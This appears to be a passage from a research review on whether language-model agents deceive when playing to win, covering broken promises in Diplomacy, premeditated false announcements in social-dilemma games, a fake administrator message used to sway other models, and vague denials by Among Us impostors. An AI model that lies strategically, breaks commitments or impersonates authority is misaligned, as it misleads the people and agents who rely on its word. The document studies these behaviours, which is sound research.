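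These percentages also aren't comparable with the 0.76% that Wongkamjan and colleagues found for CICERO, which is a share of all messages and covers only promises of particular moves. More importantly, they measure broken promises, which can result from lies, changes of mind or failed orders. The harness prompted each model to note privately, after negotiating, which agreed moves it intended to carry out. Comparing those notes with the messages would help separate these causes, but the published rates use only promises and orders.

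In one Diplomacy game, Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Italy with war in autumn 1906 unless Italy withdrew two armies. Italy complied, but France invaded anyway in spring 1908. Kimi-K2 weighed the tactical benefits of the invasion in its private diary. Kimi-K2 clearly broke the agreement, but a diary entry from 1908 can't show what it intended in 1906.

Good relations may have hurt o3's results. In games without messages, it beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points (p = 0.021), while in games with messages the gap was 0.65 points (p = 0.79). The researchers suspect that o3 hesitated to attack its allies, but the evidence is weak because they didn't test whether the two gaps differ.

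### Negotiation style

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) sorts players' messages into eight tactics, including discussing moves, sharing information, building rapport, apologising and reassuring. A language model, Qwen3-8B, labelled the messages from about 4,000 human games on webDiplomacy. The labels record whether a message contains an apology or a piece of information, but not whether the apology is sincere or the information true, so the study does not report a deception rate.

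All eight tactics correlated with gains in supply centres over the year, at between 0.13 and 0.24, and talking about moves correlated most strongly. This doesn't establish that the tactics cause success, because players in a strong position may also have more to talk about, and longer messages contain more of every tactic.

Three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters then each wrote replies in 1,000 negotiations taken from human games, without playing the games out. All three used a different mix of tactics from people, and they were especially poor at reassurance and expressing personal thoughts. Li and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on 18,420 human messages from phases in which the sender had gained centres. This brought all three closer to human style, most of all in rapport, compliments and apologies.

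Selecting messages from successful players doesn't filter out lies that worked. A model fine-tuned on those messages could learn habits like CICERO's false apologies, and the study didn't check for them.

### Plans, announcements and actions

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, recorded the plans behind their agents' promises. They had groups of five language models play simple games. In each round, every agent privately wrote down its intended action and planned announcement, made an announcement to the group, and then acted. Making an announcement did not reduce an agent's payoff or commit it to an action. Each group played ten rounds, with 20 repetitions, and the agents rated one another's trustworthiness after each round.

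The researchers call a broken announcement premeditated if the private plan already differed from it:

premeditation rate = broken announcements that contradicted the private plan / all broken announcements

When all five players ran on the same model, the share of broken announcements varied widely between games. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke one in Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, but it broke 61.9% in Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must give up some reward or everyone loses. GPT-5.2 went from 15.3% in Weakest Link to 96.7% in Diner's Dilemma, where the players split a restaurant bill and each is tempted to order the expensive meal. Llama 4 Maverick ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. In the games with the most broken announcements, over 90% of them were premeditated, except for GPT-5.2 in Volunteer's Dilemma, where only 4.5% were.

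Cheap-talk theory predicts the low rates in Weakest Link, because players there want to be understood. The Diner's Dilemma results fit the theory less well. GPT-5.2 announced the cheap meal, ordered the expensive one and earned 2.00 points per round, the same as when everyone plays selfishly. Llama 4 Maverick broke its announcements just as often, but it announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one. Its groups averaged 2.99 points, almost the maximum for full cooperation. Llama's false announcements are hard to explain as a way of winning, because they hid generous choices.

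Some models changed how often they broke their announcements as they gained experience. In Diner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. In Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke more announcements over time, rising from 10% to more than a third. In groups that mixed models, some agents treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as non-binding. Shi and colleagues found gaps of up to 5.00 points between them that lasted all ten rounds.

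The researchers acknowledge that the private plans are text the models generate, and may not reflect how the models reach their decisions. Asking a model for its intended action and its announcement separately may also suggest to it that the two should differ.

### Does playing to win produce deception?

The experiments support the claim that an agent's false messages can come from its objective, human examples, its prompt, or the rules and payoffs of the game. This claim is narrower than Park and colleagues' view that systems such as CICERO learned to deceive in order to win.

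Poker shows the effect of the objective most clearly. Libratus had no human games to imitate and no prompt, so its bluffs come from maximising winnings under the rules of poker. The objective is harder to isolate in agents that negotiate in English, because all of them learn from human text. Among negotiating agents, those of Kramár and colleagues come closest to the poker case. Their Conditional and Learned Deviators both try to win and use the same networks. Conditional Deviators break a contract whenever doing so looks better for the next turn, while Learned Deviators, tuned on whole games against opponents that punish breaches, keep nearly all of their contracts. How often these agents broke contracts thus depended on how far ahead their rule took account of the consequences.

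Comparing a model before and after training on human messages can help show how human data affects deception. Li and colleagues compared style this way, but not truthfulness. A direct test would train two copies of a dialogue model, one on all human games and the other on the same games without the turns that CICERO's developers suspected of containing lies.

Duffy and colleagues tested how prompts affect aggression by changing the instructions while keeping the model and the position fixed. Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time under a mild prompt and 24.1% under one that called them "conquistadors, not castle guards". The prompt therefore had a large effect on play, but they didn't report how it affected broken promises. Even their standard prompt set the goal of "world domination" and advised aggressive expansion.

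In a separate test, models playing Turkey were told which method to use to win over six hostile neighbours, all played by Mistral-Small. Lying improved relations in 11% of attempts, and a fake administrator's message ordering the neighbours to obey did so in 31%. Lies and sincere apologies both worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. This shows that lying can work against one small model, but the models lied because they were instructed to.

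Shi and colleagues keep the models and the three stages the same while changing the game, which isolates the effect of the rules and payoffs. Their games show the largest differences of any of these comparisons. Comparing roles within one game can serve a similar purpose. Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 games of Among Us, in which a few impostors try to eliminate the crew without being caught, with the language model Llama 3.2 controlling every player. Impostors gave somewhat more explanations and denials than crew members did. They deceived mostly through vague or hedged statements and told few outright lies. They deceived more when others pressured them, but deception had no reliable link with winning.

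The evidence suggests that playing to win leads agents to deceive when they can send false signals and benefit from doing so, and that punishment can remove most of the incentive. Playing to win doesn't explain all the deception found. CICERO's invented phone call and Llama's false announcements about cheap meals had no demonstrated strategic purpose, and the impostors' evasions didn't measurably help them.

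### From games that allow lying to settings that forbid it

A sceptic can say that a model that lies in Diplomacy is simply playing the game, since the rules permit lying, the other players expect it, and the prompt asks for victory. A person who betrays friends in the game may still be honest at work. The results of Shi and colleagues strengthen this objection, because a model's honesty in one simple game poorly predicted its honesty in the next. If the rate can go from zero to 62% when the payoffs change, a figure from Diplomacy can't predict how often the same model would mislead a customer.

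Those who take the results more seriously reply that a ban on lying makes less difference than it seems to. An agent negotiating a purchase also has private information, a goal and a partner who can't see its plans. In Kramár and colleagues' games, the Learned Deviator kept its contracts because breaches brought retaliation, and an unenforced rule would have given it no such reason. The language models also broke their announcements without any training for those games, so they were already capable of it.

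Some evidence suggests that honest habits learned elsewhere carry over into games. Milkowski and Weninger attribute the impostors' preference for vagueness to a conflict between training for factual accuracy and the demands of the role. If they are right, that training restrained the model in a game that rewards lying. When Every, an online publication, launched the Diplomacy software in 2025, its developer described Anthropic's Claude as often choosing peace over victory and o3 as scheming. These were impressions from watching games, however, and a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, acted against most of its announcements in Volunteer's Dilemma.

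None of these studies varied only whether lying was permitted. An experiment could give one model the same negotiation with identical payoffs under three sets of instructions: one that allows false promises, one that forbids them without any penalty, and one that forbids them and imposes a fine larger than the gain from lying. If the rule alone made false promises rare, results from Diplomacy would be little guide to behaviour in settings with such a rule. If false promises became rare only with the fine, the sceptic's distinction between games and work would be much weaker. The negotiations would also need an occasional late opportunity to lie without being caught, since an agent like the Learned Deviator would pass every earlier test.
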